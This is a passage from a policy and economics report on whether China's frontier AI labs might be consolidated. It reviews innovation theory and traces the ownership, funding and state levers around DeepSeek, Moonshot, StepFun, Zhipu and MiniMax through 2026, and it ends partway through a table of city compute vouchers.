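Arrow's result requires a monopoly protected from new entrants. He considered a temporary lead in an open market closer to competition. A single Chinese lab with exclusive access to chips and licences would therefore be a monopolist in his sense, but three national champions that a new company like DeepSeek could still challenge would not.

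The effect is probably small in China today, because the monopolist's disadvantage comes from profits it already earns, and independent labs such as Zhipu are losing money. A merger could create the disadvantage by ending the price war and giving the merged lab profits to protect. Competition from US labs would offset some of this, but only if Beijing allowed their models into China or judged the merged lab against them.

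Arrow accepted that a monopolist may keep more of an invention's benefits because it has no rivals to copy it, which has to be weighed against its weaker incentive to innovate. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist can even have the stronger incentive when the invention is a new product rather than a cheaper way to make an old one. In its model, a monopolist selling both products has more reason to innovate than a newcomer competing with the old product's seller if, and only if, the new product is better. AI labs work on both new products and lower costs, and a new AI model is usually meant to be better than the last. Arrow's argument therefore counts against a merged lab mainly where the goal is cheaper AI.

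### The inverted U

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) found that innovation in British industries, measured by patents, first rose and then fell as competition increased. The study measured competition by how thin firms' profit margins were, and gave more weight to patents that later patents cited.

They explain the curve with a model in which every industry has two firms. When the firms are level, competition keeps both firms' profits low, so each has a strong reason to get ahead. When one firm leads, the laggard would gain little by catching up, because fierce competition between level firms would keep its profits low. Stronger competition therefore encourages level firms to get ahead and discourages laggards from catching up.

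The model measures competition by Δ, which runs from 0.5 when level firms collude fully to 1 when they can't collude at all. If *h* is the rate at which laggards catch up by free copying and π is the leader's profit, the research effort of each level firm is

√(*h*² + 2Δπ) − *h*.

Level firms' effort rises with Δ. If free copying is impossible (*h* = 0), going from full collusion to none raises their effort by about 41 percent and, by the matching formula for laggards, cuts laggards' effort by about 20 percent.

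As competition increases, innovation across the whole industry first rises and then falls, in an inverted U, because competition also changes how often firms are technologically level. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to innovate, so industries spend most of their time level, the state in which more competition increases innovation. When competition is fierce, one firm soon gets ahead and the laggard is slow to catch up. Industries then spend most of their time with a leader and a discouraged laggard, and more competition reduces innovation.

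For China, the theory's implications depend on which rivals matter. The leading Chinese labs are fairly close to one another, which favours keeping them in competition, but they lag behind US labs, and a price war at home lowers the reward for catching up. This could justify limiting the price war, but it only weakly supports a full merger. The model has two firms at every level of competition, and Aghion and colleagues deliberately measured competition by profit margins rather than the number of firms. Their curve therefore can't show whether five labs are better than one.

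### Bad projects that nobody stops

The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the idea of the soft budget constraint around 1980 to explain why state firms in socialist economies could keep losing money. According to Maskin and Xu's *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (2001), Kornai stressed that officials renegotiated firms' finances after the fact and had close administrative ties to the firms. Politics can explain many such rescues, since closing a firm eliminates jobs. But Eric Maskin and Mathias Dewatripont showed in 1995 that even a funder who cares only about profit may be unable to stop a bad project.

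Suppose some projects take one year and others take two, and each year costs $1 billion. The developer knows which kind it has, but the funder finds out only after paying for the first year. A slow project costs $2 billion and returns $1.5 billion in total, so it isn't worth starting. But once the funder has spent the first billion, spending a second will return $1.5 billion, so a sensible funder pays. Developers with slow projects foresee this and apply for money anyway.

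If the money is divided between two banks, neither can afford both years of a slow project, so the developer has to ask the second bank for the second billion. That bank would take a share of the return, so the first bank has less reason to supervise the project carefully during the first year. Less supervision makes the project less likely to pay off. The second bank may therefore refuse to lend, and developers who expect a refusal don't start slow projects.

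In this model, the number of funders matters more than the number of labs. Maskin and Xu conclude that making state-owned firms compete won't harden their budgets while one institution still finances them all. A merged lab with several independent investors could therefore have a harder budget than five Chinese labs that all depended on a single state fund. China's provinces may help harden the labs' budgets. Maskin and Xu describe an argument that giving local governments control of their own finances hardened budgets in China, because no single local government could afford to keep rescuing loss-making firms.

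The number of labs matters more in a model by Ilya Segal that Maskin and Xu also describe. A monopolist can choose not to cut its costs and rely on the government to cover its losses. Suppose it would earn $2 billion if it improved and lose $1 billion if it didn't, but its output would be worth $10 billion to society even if it didn't improve. The government would then rather cover the loss than let the firm close. If the firm can bargain for half of that $10 billion, it has $4 billion left after its loss, which is more than it would earn by improving. With many firms in the industry, the government can let the inefficient ones close, so each firm does better by improving. A country's only frontier lab would have the same kind of bargaining power as the monopolist.

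In *Innovation and Financial Constraints Centralised and Decentralised Economies*, Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu applied the idea to research. An innovator often discovers partway through that a project will be too expensive. If the project has several independent investors, the innovator expects no rescue and stops. A central funder can't credibly threaten to cut off funding, so it tries to identify bad projects in advance with experts and committees. They write that it is "too-early-to know" which projects are bad at that stage, and "too-late-to stop" them once the problems appear.

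*Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* (Qian and Xu, 1998) finds that this advance screening delays innovation, rejects promising projects and can reduce the number of parallel attempts. The damage is greatest when prior knowledge is poor and the research stage is cheap. Qian and Xu use this to explain why centralised economies did badly in computers but not in nuclear technology or aerospace, where the basic physics was well understood. Frontier AI falls between these cases. Nobody knows the best approach, as with early computers, but testing an approach at full scale is expensive, so a central funder loses less by trying fewer of them.

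Central funders do sometimes stop bad projects. In *The Political Economy of a Soviet Military R&D Failure*, Harrison studied Soviet attempts in the 1930s to power aircraft with steam turbines. Officials often kept project budgets loose but tightened them periodically. The state funders of a merged Chinese lab might therefore eventually stop a failing approach, though later than private investors would.

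### One Western project or several

Forethought, a research organisation, has applied similar reasoning to the question of whether Western countries should pool their work on AGI in one project. Pooling compute would speed the project up, while bureaucracy, reduced innovation and Chinese countermeasures could slow it down. Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that a single project would be harmful on balance, mainly because it would concentrate too much power.

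The argument about speed applies to China with little change. A merged Chinese lab would gain compute but might lose innovation, for the reasons given by Nelson and by Qian and Xu. The case for fewer labs under Forethought's revenue test is stronger in China than in the US, because Chinese AI companies earn much less to cover similar costs. Forethought also counts antitrust law as a barrier to a single Western project, but antitrust law would hardly stop a merger ordered by the Chinese government.

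Forethought expects China to speed up if the West centralises. A Chinese merger could likewise prompt Washington to pool US labs, which would cancel part of China's gain.

Forethought says one project would probably be harder to steal from than several, but would attract more serious attacks. The risk of theft matters less in China while the leading labs publish their weights, but it would matter a great deal if the merged lab kept its models secret.

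The concern about power doesn't apply as easily to China. Forethought values independent companies because they can expose wrongdoing and keep a project separate from the government. Chinese companies are already less independent, so a merger would remove less of their independence. Party leaders might even welcome the closer control. The concern is also about whether a merger would be good for the world, which has little bearing on whether China would fall behind.

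Forethought also describes a compromise that would suit China's chip shortage. A central project would do only safety testing and pre-training, the expensive first stage of building a model. It would then share models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would pool chips for the stage where a single attempt needs the most, while companies would still compete on the later work, which needs fewer. All of them would still depend on the central project's choice of model design.

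### Predictions that history can test

Huang and Xu (1999), in *Institutions, Innovations, and Growth*, apply the soft budget argument to whole economies. When research is very uncertain, economies with many independent funders should grow faster because they stop bad projects sooner. But an economy with a single funder may invest more and grow faster when most projects are likely to work, as in imitation.

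Combined with the arguments about fixed costs and parallel attempts, this suggests what to look for in industries that governments merged:

1. Merged industries should do relatively well in catch-up work with large fixed costs, where engineers know the target and one big factory or programme beats several small ones.
2. They should do worse in frontier work with an unclear path. The typical failure should be a long commitment to one design after rivals abroad have moved to a better one.
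3. A merged organisation that keeps competing teams until it can test their work should do better than one that chooses from plans.
4. Industries with several independent funders should abandon failing projects sooner than industries with one, even if they have the same number of firms.

Governments tend to merge industries that are already in trouble. This could make mergers look bad everywhere, but it wouldn't explain why they did worse in industries at the technological frontier than in those still catching up. The most telling case would be an industry that gained on foreign leaders after a merger and then stalled when it had nobody left to copy.

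## Who owns and funds the Chinese labs

Under the soft budget argument, how readily a lab drops bad projects depends partly on how many independent investors it has. Company registers and prospectuses show how many there are. These records are less useful for working out who could order a merger, because investors in several Chinese labs have few or no votes.

### How an ownership trace works

Companies in mainland China list their direct shareholders in a public registry. Many of these shareholders are partnerships with uninformative names, so an analyst looks up who owns each partnership, then who owns those owners, until they reach a person or a government body. Multiplying the stakes along this chain gives the final owner's share. If a city finance bureau owns 30 percent of a fund, and the fund owns 10 percent of a lab, the bureau has a "look-through" stake of 3 percent in the lab.

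That 3 percent is the finance bureau's share of the investment. The fund's manager normally votes the whole 10 percent, and the bureau may have no say in the vote.

Chinese company records also leave out shareholders who invest through a company abroad. Most of the five independent labs began with a holding company abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands, and beneath it a Chinese company that employs the staff and earns the revenue. Founders and foreign venture funds often hold their shares in the holding company, which files nothing in China, while government bodies hold theirs in the Chinese company. WireScreen's trace of the five labs on 6 August 2026 therefore covers only the Chinese company in most cases. Reports put Alibaba's stake in Moonshot, for example, anywhere from the mid-teens to 36 percent, and neither company has confirmed a figure.

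More of this ownership is becoming visible because regulators are pressing companies to give up their foreign holding structures. StepFun dismantled its structure in April 2026, and Moonshot is reportedly considering doing the same.

### DeepSeek's first outside money

DeepSeek took no outside investment for its first three years. Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund paid for everything, and in 2024 he said he had no plans to raise money soon. 动察Beating's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026), a Chinese account of the fundraising, attributes his later decision to raise money largely to staff losses. Ten of the nearly 300 authors on DeepSeek's V4 technical report had already left when it came out in April, including one who went to Tencent and another who went to ByteDance. Employees held share options, but nobody could say what these were worth until an outside investor valued the company. DeepSeek also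 wanted its own data centres, which would cost more than the hedge fund could easily pay. According to The Information, DeepSeek also sought investment because Anthropic's Mythos model had "spooked" the company.

The round closed in June 2026 at about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Liang invested about 20 billion, Tencent about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. NetEase, JD.com, IDG Capital and Monolith invested roughly 3 billion each, and two smaller investment firms about 1.5 billion each. The national AI fund contributed about 1 billion.

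Liang chose most of the investors. One state-backed fund offered 3 billion yuan through an intermediary, received a company email address and heard nothing more.

According to Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*, which relayed The Information's reporting, commercial investors in DeepSeek had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages. They got no voting rights and can't sell for five years. The national AI fund instead bought shares in DeepSeek directly, received voting rights and, as TrendForce (2026) noted, was exempt from the five-year lock-up.

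The national AI fund is the only outside investor that votes at DeepSeek, which led to headlines suggesting that only the state has a vote. But Liang, who holds 81.6 percent of the company according to WireScreen, votes his own shares and also controls the commercial investors' partnership as its manager. The July register, described in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026), gave the fund about 0.28 percent of the shares and the partnership about 8.52 percent. Liang would therefore easily outvote the state in an ordinary shareholder vote.

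A small direct stake may still be useful to Beijing. It probably lets the fund see more of DeepSeek's affairs than Tencent can, even though Tencent invested ten times as much. A government can also attach a veto to a tiny holding, but accounts of the deal mention no such right. If officials wanted to change what DeepSeek trains, they would have stronger tools than 0.28 percent of the votes, including licences and the supply of chips.

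### The second round and the planned listing

Talks on another funding round began in mid-July with a target of at least 10 billion yuan, but DeepSeek suspended them within days. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, attribute the suspension partly to Liang's anger at online reports of what he had told his first investors. The talks restarted quietly in August, and the round closed in October at about 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion), more than twice the size of the first.

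The two rounds compare as follows, in billions of yuan. The June figures come from 动察Beating. The October figures combine amounts in 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) with estimates from the partnership shares that 杨 lists in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026).

| Investor | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | none reported |
| Tencent | 10 | 10 |
| CATL and related funds | 5 | 10 |
| Monolith | 3 | 7.5 |
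| IDG Capital | 3 | 3.5 |
| NetEase | 3 | 2.5 |
| JD.com | 3 | none reported |
| Loyal Valley and Shixiang | 3 | 7 |
| National AI fund | 1 | 1 |
| Other state investors | none reported | about 27.5 |
| Others | none reported | about 36.5 |
| Total | 51 | 105.5 |

State investors supplied 2 percent of the money in June and 27 percent in October. The new investors included China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and the investment bank CITIC Securities. Across both rounds, the state supplied about 19 percent.

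Its share of the votes hardly changed. 郑 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that the October investors also joined a partnership without voting rights. The company that runs this partnership contributed 0.0001 percent of the partnership's capital, and Liang owns 99 percent of that company.

The November register allows a rough update of WireScreen's figures. New shares make up 17.43 percent of DeepSeek, and the second partnership holds 17.27 percent. The remaining 0.16 percent is about what 1 billion yuan would have bought, and the national AI fund isn't among the partnership's 31 new members. So the fund almost certainly invested directly again, which would bring its voting stake to about 0.4 percent. Liang's stake would have fallen from 81.6 percent to about 67 percent. State investors, including state-owned companies, would together hold an economic stake of about 5 percent.

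State investors don't appear to have had much bargaining power either. 杨 reports that investors who asked for better terms were usually told there was nothing to negotiate. At least one state investor stayed out because its rules barred this kind of structure. DeepSeek also rejected some would-be investors after checking who was behind them. *DeepSeek上市进度加快，朱一明参与投资* (邹, 2026) reports that Liang preferred industrial companies that could help DeepSeek, and that an investor from a state fund had to write a paragraph explaining what his institution could offer.

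DeepSeek needs the money mainly for compute. According to figures 邹 cites, it spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 1.2 billion in all of 2025. Its revenue in those seven months was only 475 million yuan.

The company is also preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, an exchange for technology companies. It has hired CITIC Securities, now one of its investors, to handle the listing. It plans to file by the end of 2026 and list in 2027, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026). A prospectus would replace many of the estimates above with audited figures. If DeepSeek files on schedule, securities rules would prevent investors who bought in October from selling until 2029. The original terms bar the June investors from selling until 2031, although some have been trying to renegotiate.

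Beijing has made this route easier. In June 2026 the Shanghai exchange issued a guideline that lets developers of large AI models list before they make a profit. According to 字母榜's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026), a company needs a widely used model and a place in recognised rankings, and it must either have a clear technical lead or be leading a national AI task. The national-task option rewards labs for taking on state assignments. But any lab that qualifies can list, and a government planning to fold its labs into one project would have little reason to help them sell shares separately.

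### The other four labs

WireScreen traced Moonshot's shareholders to their final owners and found that eighteen government bodies hold a combined 18.1 percent of the company. These stakes are all indirect, since none of the thirteen shareholders on Moonshot's register is a government body. Founder Yang Zhilin holds 51.8 percent, and the other direct shareholders are Tencent and various individuals, funds and partnerships.

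The national social security fund is by far the largest of the eighteen, with 7.4 percent. Shenzhen's finance bureau has 2.7 percent, and SASAC, the central government's holding agency, has 1.3 percent. The city of Yangzhou has about 1 percent, and most of the rest have less. WireScreen records state enterprises (4.5 percent) and government guidance funds (3.6 percent) separately and warns against adding them to the total.

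The 18.1 percent is a weaker sign of state control than it looks. A pension reserve holds two-fifths of it, and the other seventeen bodies answer to several different governments. To vote together, all eighteen would have to persuade the managers of the funds through which they hold their stakes, and Yang would still outvote them.

Shanghai state investment vehicles, China Life and Pudong Venture Capital joined StepFun's funding round in January 2026. Their stakes are hard to measure because StepFun then converted into a joint-stock company, and WireScreen was still waiting for the rebuilt shareholder register in August. StepFun is reportedly preparing to list in Hong Kong.

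Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax the next day. According to Zhipu's prospectus, government bodies own 4.9 percent of the company and Tsinghua University owns another 3.5 percent. Eight shareholders who have agreed to act together control 30.2 percent. At MiniMax, founder Yan Junjie's investment vehicles own less than a quarter of the shares, but special voting rights gave him 72.1 percent of the votes at listing. Alibaba is MiniMax's largest outside shareholder, with 12.6 percent.

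| Lab | Who controls it | Stake traced to government bodies, August 2026 | Stock market |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | 0.28% | Shanghai listing planned |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin, with 51.8% of the Beijing company | 18.1% | Hong Kong listing reportedly planned |
| StepFun | Unclear until the new register appears | Not yet known | Hong Kong listing reportedly planned |
| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together | 4.9% | Hong Kong, January 2026 |
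| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, through special voting rights | None listed | Hong Kong, January 2026 |

In August, Moonshot had the largest traced government stake of the labs, but its founder held a majority of its Chinese company. DeepSeek was the only lab where the state had a direct vote, even though its known government stake was the smallest. Ranking the labs by the size of the government's stake therefore gives a different order from ranking them by the state's voting rights.

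### Rivals with the same shareholders

Tencent has invested in all five labs and Alibaba in three, though both also build competing models. The venture firm HongShan is a shareholder in four of the five. Among state-owned companies, China Mobile has invested in Moonshot and DeepSeek, and China Life in StepFun and DeepSeek.

When two competitors undercut each other, an investor in both loses on one much of what it gains on the other. Tencent might therefore prefer the labs to specialise, or two of them to merge. The labs could then consolidate for commercial reasons, without any official asking them to.

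Tencent's position at DeepSeek shows why this is unlikely to go far at present. Tencent paid 20 billion yuan over two rounds for an economic stake of roughly 4 percent and no voting rights. Its financial interest evidently didn't stop it from hiring a core author of DeepSeek's first large model shortly before the June round. ByteDance, which escalated the 2024 price war, invested in neither round and has no such interest to protect.

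Shared shareholders would matter more if Beijing decided on a merger. China Mobile would be a shareholder on both sides of a merger between Moonshot and DeepSeek, and officials could tell it to support the merger. They would still need Liang and Yang to agree, or a way to force them that doesn't depend on shares.

### Start-ups that left the frontier

Commercial pressure has caused the clearest reduction so far in the number of Chinese frontier labs. Two of the six "AI tigers" of 2024 have dropped out of the leading group. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, stopped pursuing the largest models in early 2025 and turned to business software, built partly on DeepSeek's models. Baichuan narrowed its work to medical AI and still trains models for that field. Both companies still develop AI, but they no longer compete to build the best general-purpose model.

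Free models probably sped up these exits. Once DeepSeek was giving away a strong model, a small company had little to gain from spending heavily on a slightly worse one, and the price war had already cut what it could charge. Both exits can be explained without a state plan, and neither company handed its researchers and chips to a national project.

Which labs exit next may depend on which can still raise money. DeepSeek raised about 156 billion yuan ($23 billion) in five months. Moonshot had raised more than $3.9 billion in 2026 by May, and MiniMax raised HK$16 billion (about $2 billion) in July. Listed labs can sell more shares, but only at a price the market will pay, and Zhipu's shares fell from a peak of HK$2,980 in June to HK$484.8 at the close on 20 October, according to 动察Beating. If spending on compute keeps rising as it has at DeepSeek, a lack of investment could reduce the number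 of labs even if Beijing does not intervene.

A state investor would then have to let the lab fail, rescue it or arrange for a stronger lab to absorb it, a choice state investors have mostly avoided so far. Many of Moonshot's government owners are small and far removed from the company, which makes a joint rescue hard to organise. StepFun's Shanghai backers are fewer and closer to the company, and the city would lose a local champion if it failed.

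### Whether a "national team" is forming

In May 2026, the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported that China's "national team" of state investors was consolidating around a select group of AI companies (Cheng, 2026, *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*). The article's main evidence was Moonshot's new shareholders: a Beijing AI fund, a fund under the state-owned Shanghai Guosheng Group, and China Mobile. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told the newspaper that such investors increasingly bring computing power and data as well as capital.

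Cheng also relayed reports that the state's semiconductor fund, the Big Fund, was in talks to lead DeepSeek's first round. A month later, the smaller national AI fund instead supplied 2 percent of the money, a much weaker sign of a national team. Moonshot's round also had a private lead investor, the venture arm of the delivery company Meituan. In both cases the state invested in a company that private investors were already backing.

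The jump to 27 percent in October adds support to Cheng's reading. State telecoms companies and financial institutions put about 28 billion yuan into DeepSeek, and no other independent lab is known to have received state money on that scale. If the same investors now turned down Moonshot or StepFun, the state would be starting to choose a champion.

For now, though, state investors back at least four of the five independent labs. These labs compete for the same customers and researchers, and their government backers include rival cities. State investment is therefore spread across competing companies rather than concentrated in a single national team.

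Of the four degrees of consolidation, the ownership record up to November 2026 fits the weakest, in which the state invests in several rival labs. The labs still have separate compute budgets, and no shareholder, public or private, controls more than one of them. The first sign of a move towards a short list would probably be which labs receive the next large investments. A full merger would show up in voting rights, and the state holds less than 0.5% of the votes at DeepSeek.

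## How the Chinese state steers labs without owning them

The Chinese state has few votes at the leading labs, but it controls much of what they need. Officials decide which chatbots can launch, which chips are cheap to use, where data centres go and which researchers may travel. Any of these powers could help Beijing merge the labs, but so far officials have mostly used them to set conditions for all the labs at once.

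### The national team list

China has already tried giving AI companies separate fields. In November 2017 the science ministry named four companies to a "national team". It assigned self-driving cars to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent, and voice technology to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company. SenseTime joined in 2018 for computer vision, and ten more companies, including Huawei, followed in 2019. Each company was supposed to build a platform that other firms in its field could use.

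A place on the list didn't give a company exclusive rights to its field. If the ministry had enforced this division, each field would have had one dominant company, but Singer and Sheehan describe 2017 to early 2020 as a time of heavy investment and minimal regulation. General-purpose language models weren't among the original fields, and after ChatGPT appeared, all four original members released competing chatbots. None of the five independent labs was among the fifteen companies, and four of the five didn't exist yet in 2019.

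Officials chose fields that were sensible by the standards of 2017 but missed the one that became most important. This did little damage because new companies could enter it anyway.

### AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan

The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mainly promotes the use of AI. According to American Affairs, its targets are 70 percent integration of AI in six key areas by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. China doesn't need to merge its labs into one to reach these targets. Competition between labs probably helps, since it lowers prices and cheap models spread faster.

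One follow-up document looks more selective. In January 2026 the industry ministry (MIIT) and other agencies called for three to five general-purpose industrial models in China's factories by 2027, along with 1,000 industrial AI agents. If the ministry chose those few models, their makers would have a large advantage in selling to manufacturers. But American Affairs reads the numbers as signals of priorities, and local officials work out the details.

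The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan. The passage most relevant to consolidation gives "leading enterprises" more autonomy in state-funded projects, as Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's CSET points out in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). They can choose their technical routes and partners and decide how to spend the money. This makes it easier for companies to pursue different approaches, in line with the economic case for parallel research, but it also favours companies that are already large. Murphy warns that the plan has few specifics.

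### Model registration

Since August 2023, the CAC has required public AI services to register and undergo a security assessment that includes close scrutiny of political content. In the first month, it cleared start-ups such as Zhipu and MiniMax as well as Baidu and ByteDance. By the end of 2024 it had registered 302 services, so the requirement does little to limit the number of competitors.

Registration could become more restrictive as models become more dangerous. After Xi's speech at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China predicted in DigiChina's *Forum* that Beijing would step up testing before release and tighten the rules on what companies can publish. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group said that officials considered the safety of the underlying models a distant concern when Chinese models lagged, but take it more seriously now because the models are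 close to the frontier. This matches the earlier pattern in which Beijing tightens control when it feels strong.

Strict testing would take a larger share of a small lab's budget than of Alibaba's or Tencent's, so it could reduce the number of labs even if nobody intended that. The CAC can also single out companies. In September, Gizmodo reported that the CAC was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to Claude, Anthropic's model. The CAC could use this power to hold back one lab's products while approving another's, although there is no sign that it has done so to help a favoured lab.

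### Guidance on chips

Beijing wants Chinese companies to rely less on Nvidia. According to Yu, its main tools are procurement mandates, tax breaks and informal guidance to state-linked clouds and data centres. Together these guarantee some demand for Chinese chips even while imported ones remain better.

Many of the incentives favour domestic products on price. Charles Sun of Yale's management school writes in DigiChina's forum that the finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent discount for domestic products when government buyers compare bids, so a Chinese server priced at $100,000 would count as costing $80,000. He adds that subsidies have reportedly halved electricity costs for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. The city of Beijing refunds 40 percent of the cost of Chinese computing power but only 30 percent for foreign, according to American Affairs.

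Zhipu adapted its models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon before the Five-Year Plan was final. Sun says compatibility with Chinese hardware had become a practical requirement for winning large public contracts.

Sun argues that the state shapes incentives without telling firms which chips to adopt, but this may understate how directly it intervenes. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

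Chip guidance makes the labs more alike. If they all have to work with the same weaker chips, a hardware problem can slow all of them at once, so their chances of success in the parallel-attempts model become less independent. China could therefore lose some of the benefit of having several labs without merging any of them.

Rationing Chinese chips would do more to concentrate the industry. For now, according to Yu, several suppliers share a protected market, including Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads, Biren and Alibaba. Alibaba has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips, so it depends less on Huawei than a start-up would.

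### The national computing grid

The planning agency's network of computing hubs brings rival labs' work to the same places. One is Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with a direct optical cable to Beijing. *China establishes National Data Group in Xiong'an* (Tao and Ma, 2026) reports that Ulanqab's data centres have 190,000 petaflops of capacity, where one petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. About 75,000 of these handle work from Beijing, including large-model training for ByteDance, DeepSeek and Baidu.

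Ulanqab's computing work for Beijing would take up the equivalent of about 18,500 H100s at the conversion rate American Affairs uses for Guizhou, although the two places may measure capacity differently. That is a modest amount for three major developers and any other users to share. The three developers train separate models there, so they pool land and electricity more than research.

The Five-Year Plan goes further, calling for a unified national network that sends work to underused data centres and proposing to explore building "ultra-large" computing clusters. An existing national platform lists over 2,000 computing products and connects to more than 300 large models. Developers still choose what to rent there, but if a very large cluster could run only one project at a time, somebody would have to decide which project got to use it.

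The plan may also concentrate computing power by encouraging wider use of cloud services, which would move work to large platforms such as Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud. An official think tank puts cloud utilisation at about 28 percent in China and 60 percent in the US. The big platforms use chips more efficiently than small data centres, so the move makes sense when chips are scarce. But Alibaba and Huawei also build AI models, so if they end up with most of the chips, independent labs will have to rent from their competitors or build their own data centres, as DeepSeek wants to do.

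### Keeping researchers and companies in China

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that top AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to travel abroad. China already had similar rules for nuclear scientists and executives of state companies, and had now extended them to private technology companies (吳, 2026, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*).

Under new national rules that took effect on 15 September, people who break the rules on importing or exporting technology can face exit bans, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that the new rules give officials a "wide remit". Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel, even for short trips. This isn't a blanket ban, but officials reportedly plan to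 extend the requirement to more people.

These limits keep researchers in the country without assigning them to a lab, so a DeepSeek researcher who can't easily move to California can still move to ByteDance. The limits would be useful in a merger because researchers who disliked the new organisation would have fewer places to go. But the limits may also persuade ambitious people to leave China early in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to restrict.

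Pressure on labs to dismantle offshore holding structures keeps ownership in China in much the same way. When a lab's parent company is in the Cayman Islands, a foreign buyer can take over the parent without directly buying shares in the Chinese company. Moving ownership to China makes such a sale easier for Beijing to stop, but it also makes foreign investment harder. If state funds and state companies replace foreign investors, the labs will remain separate but have fewer independent funders. By the soft budget argument, they would then probably be slower to abandon bad projects.

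The Manus case showed that moving abroad may not put a company out of Beijing's reach. Manus makes an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until it turned Manus into a Singapore company in mid-2025 and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought Manus that December, and in April 2026 Beijing blocked the purchase on national security grounds. The NDRC, China's planning agency, reportedly told Meta to reverse the deal, according to Telecompaper's *Manus to separate from Meta following China adjudication*.

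*Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reported that Meta had cut its operational and data ties with Manus by June. In August Manus announced that it would become independent again, and by October it had raised $500 million. So the order prevented a merger. Beijing could have pushed Manus to sell itself to Alibaba or Tencent, but there is no report that it did. Manus isn't a frontier lab, so its case is limited evidence of how Beijing would treat one that tried to leave.

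### China National Data Group

The clearest recent case of centralisation is in data. On 20 October 2026 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang opened China National Data Group in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing that Xi has personally promoted. The group became the hundredth company the central government administers directly.

The group has 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) of registered capital and seven shareholders, all of them state bodies or state-owned companies. Stokols (2026), in *China’s National Data Group 国家数据集团*, lists their stakes:

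| Shareholder | Stake |
|---|---|
| SASAC | 20% |
| China Telecom | 15% |
| China Mobile | 15% |
| China Unicom | 15% |
| State Grid | 12.5% |
| China Southern Power Grid | 12.5% |
| China Xiong'an Group | 10% |

China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026) instead names the State Council and Xiong'an's administrative committee as two of the founders. The accounts largely agree, since SASAC invests on the State Council's behalf and both include a stake from Xiong'an.

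The telecoms and power companies together hold 70 percent, and they have extensive data about how people and businesses behave. The group's chairman, Jian Qin, used to run China Unicom. Its general manager, Chen Ronghui, was deputy head of the National Data Administration and had earlier run a provincial data company in Fujian. The administration will continue to write the rules, and the group will develop and sell data.

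The group describes itself as a "national team" for data services and plans to connect data infrastructure and promote innovation in data technology. According to Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026), it has promised the AI industry high-quality datasets and corpora (large collections of text or other material) for training. Useful data is scattered across many departments and industries that rarely share it.

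Local governments have tried to solve this problem for a decade with little success. Guizhou opened the first data exchange in 2015, and a manager there predicted 10 billion yuan of trading. By 2019 the exchange was handling about 5 million yuan a year. Companies could trade data through ordinary contracts, and many worried that using an exchange would reveal trade secrets or attract regulators. Most provinces also set up their own state-owned data companies. Stokols sees the new group as an attempt to consolidate the exchanges and provincial companies.

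This is state-led consolidation of the supply of data, which labs need, rather than of the labs themselves. The group has no stake in a lab, and none of its announced tasks involves training a general-purpose model. If it sells the same datasets to everyone, it could help smaller labs, which find it harder to collect their own data. An adviser to the data administration told China Daily that the changes would give more companies access to valuable data.

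The group will also have limited control over the labs because the labs have other sources of data. Companies produced about 90 percent of the growth in China's data output in 2025, according to an official survey that Xinhua cites, although that figure presumably includes state-owned companies. Labs also train on public text from around the world.

The Five-Year Plan promises to share scientific data, and Murphy asks who will decide which companies receive it and how much. The same question applies to the data group, particularly because China Telecom and China Mobile own shares in both the group and DeepSeek. An exclusive deal for one lab would make the group a tool for choosing a champion, but nobody has reported one.

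### Provinces and cities pull the other way

The central government has been centralising data, while local governments have been funding more AI companies because visible results help their officials win promotion. In *China's growth machines*, Rivaton and Southwood therefore compare China to a continent-sized Silicon Valley and reject the idea that it is a command economy.

Even national money encourages this rivalry. Provinces that want support from the national AI fund usually have to contribute their own money, and local officials then want a local company or data centre in return.

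Cities compete most openly through vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for computing power. A typical voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. American Affairs gives these rates:

| City | Share of costs the city pays |
|---|---|
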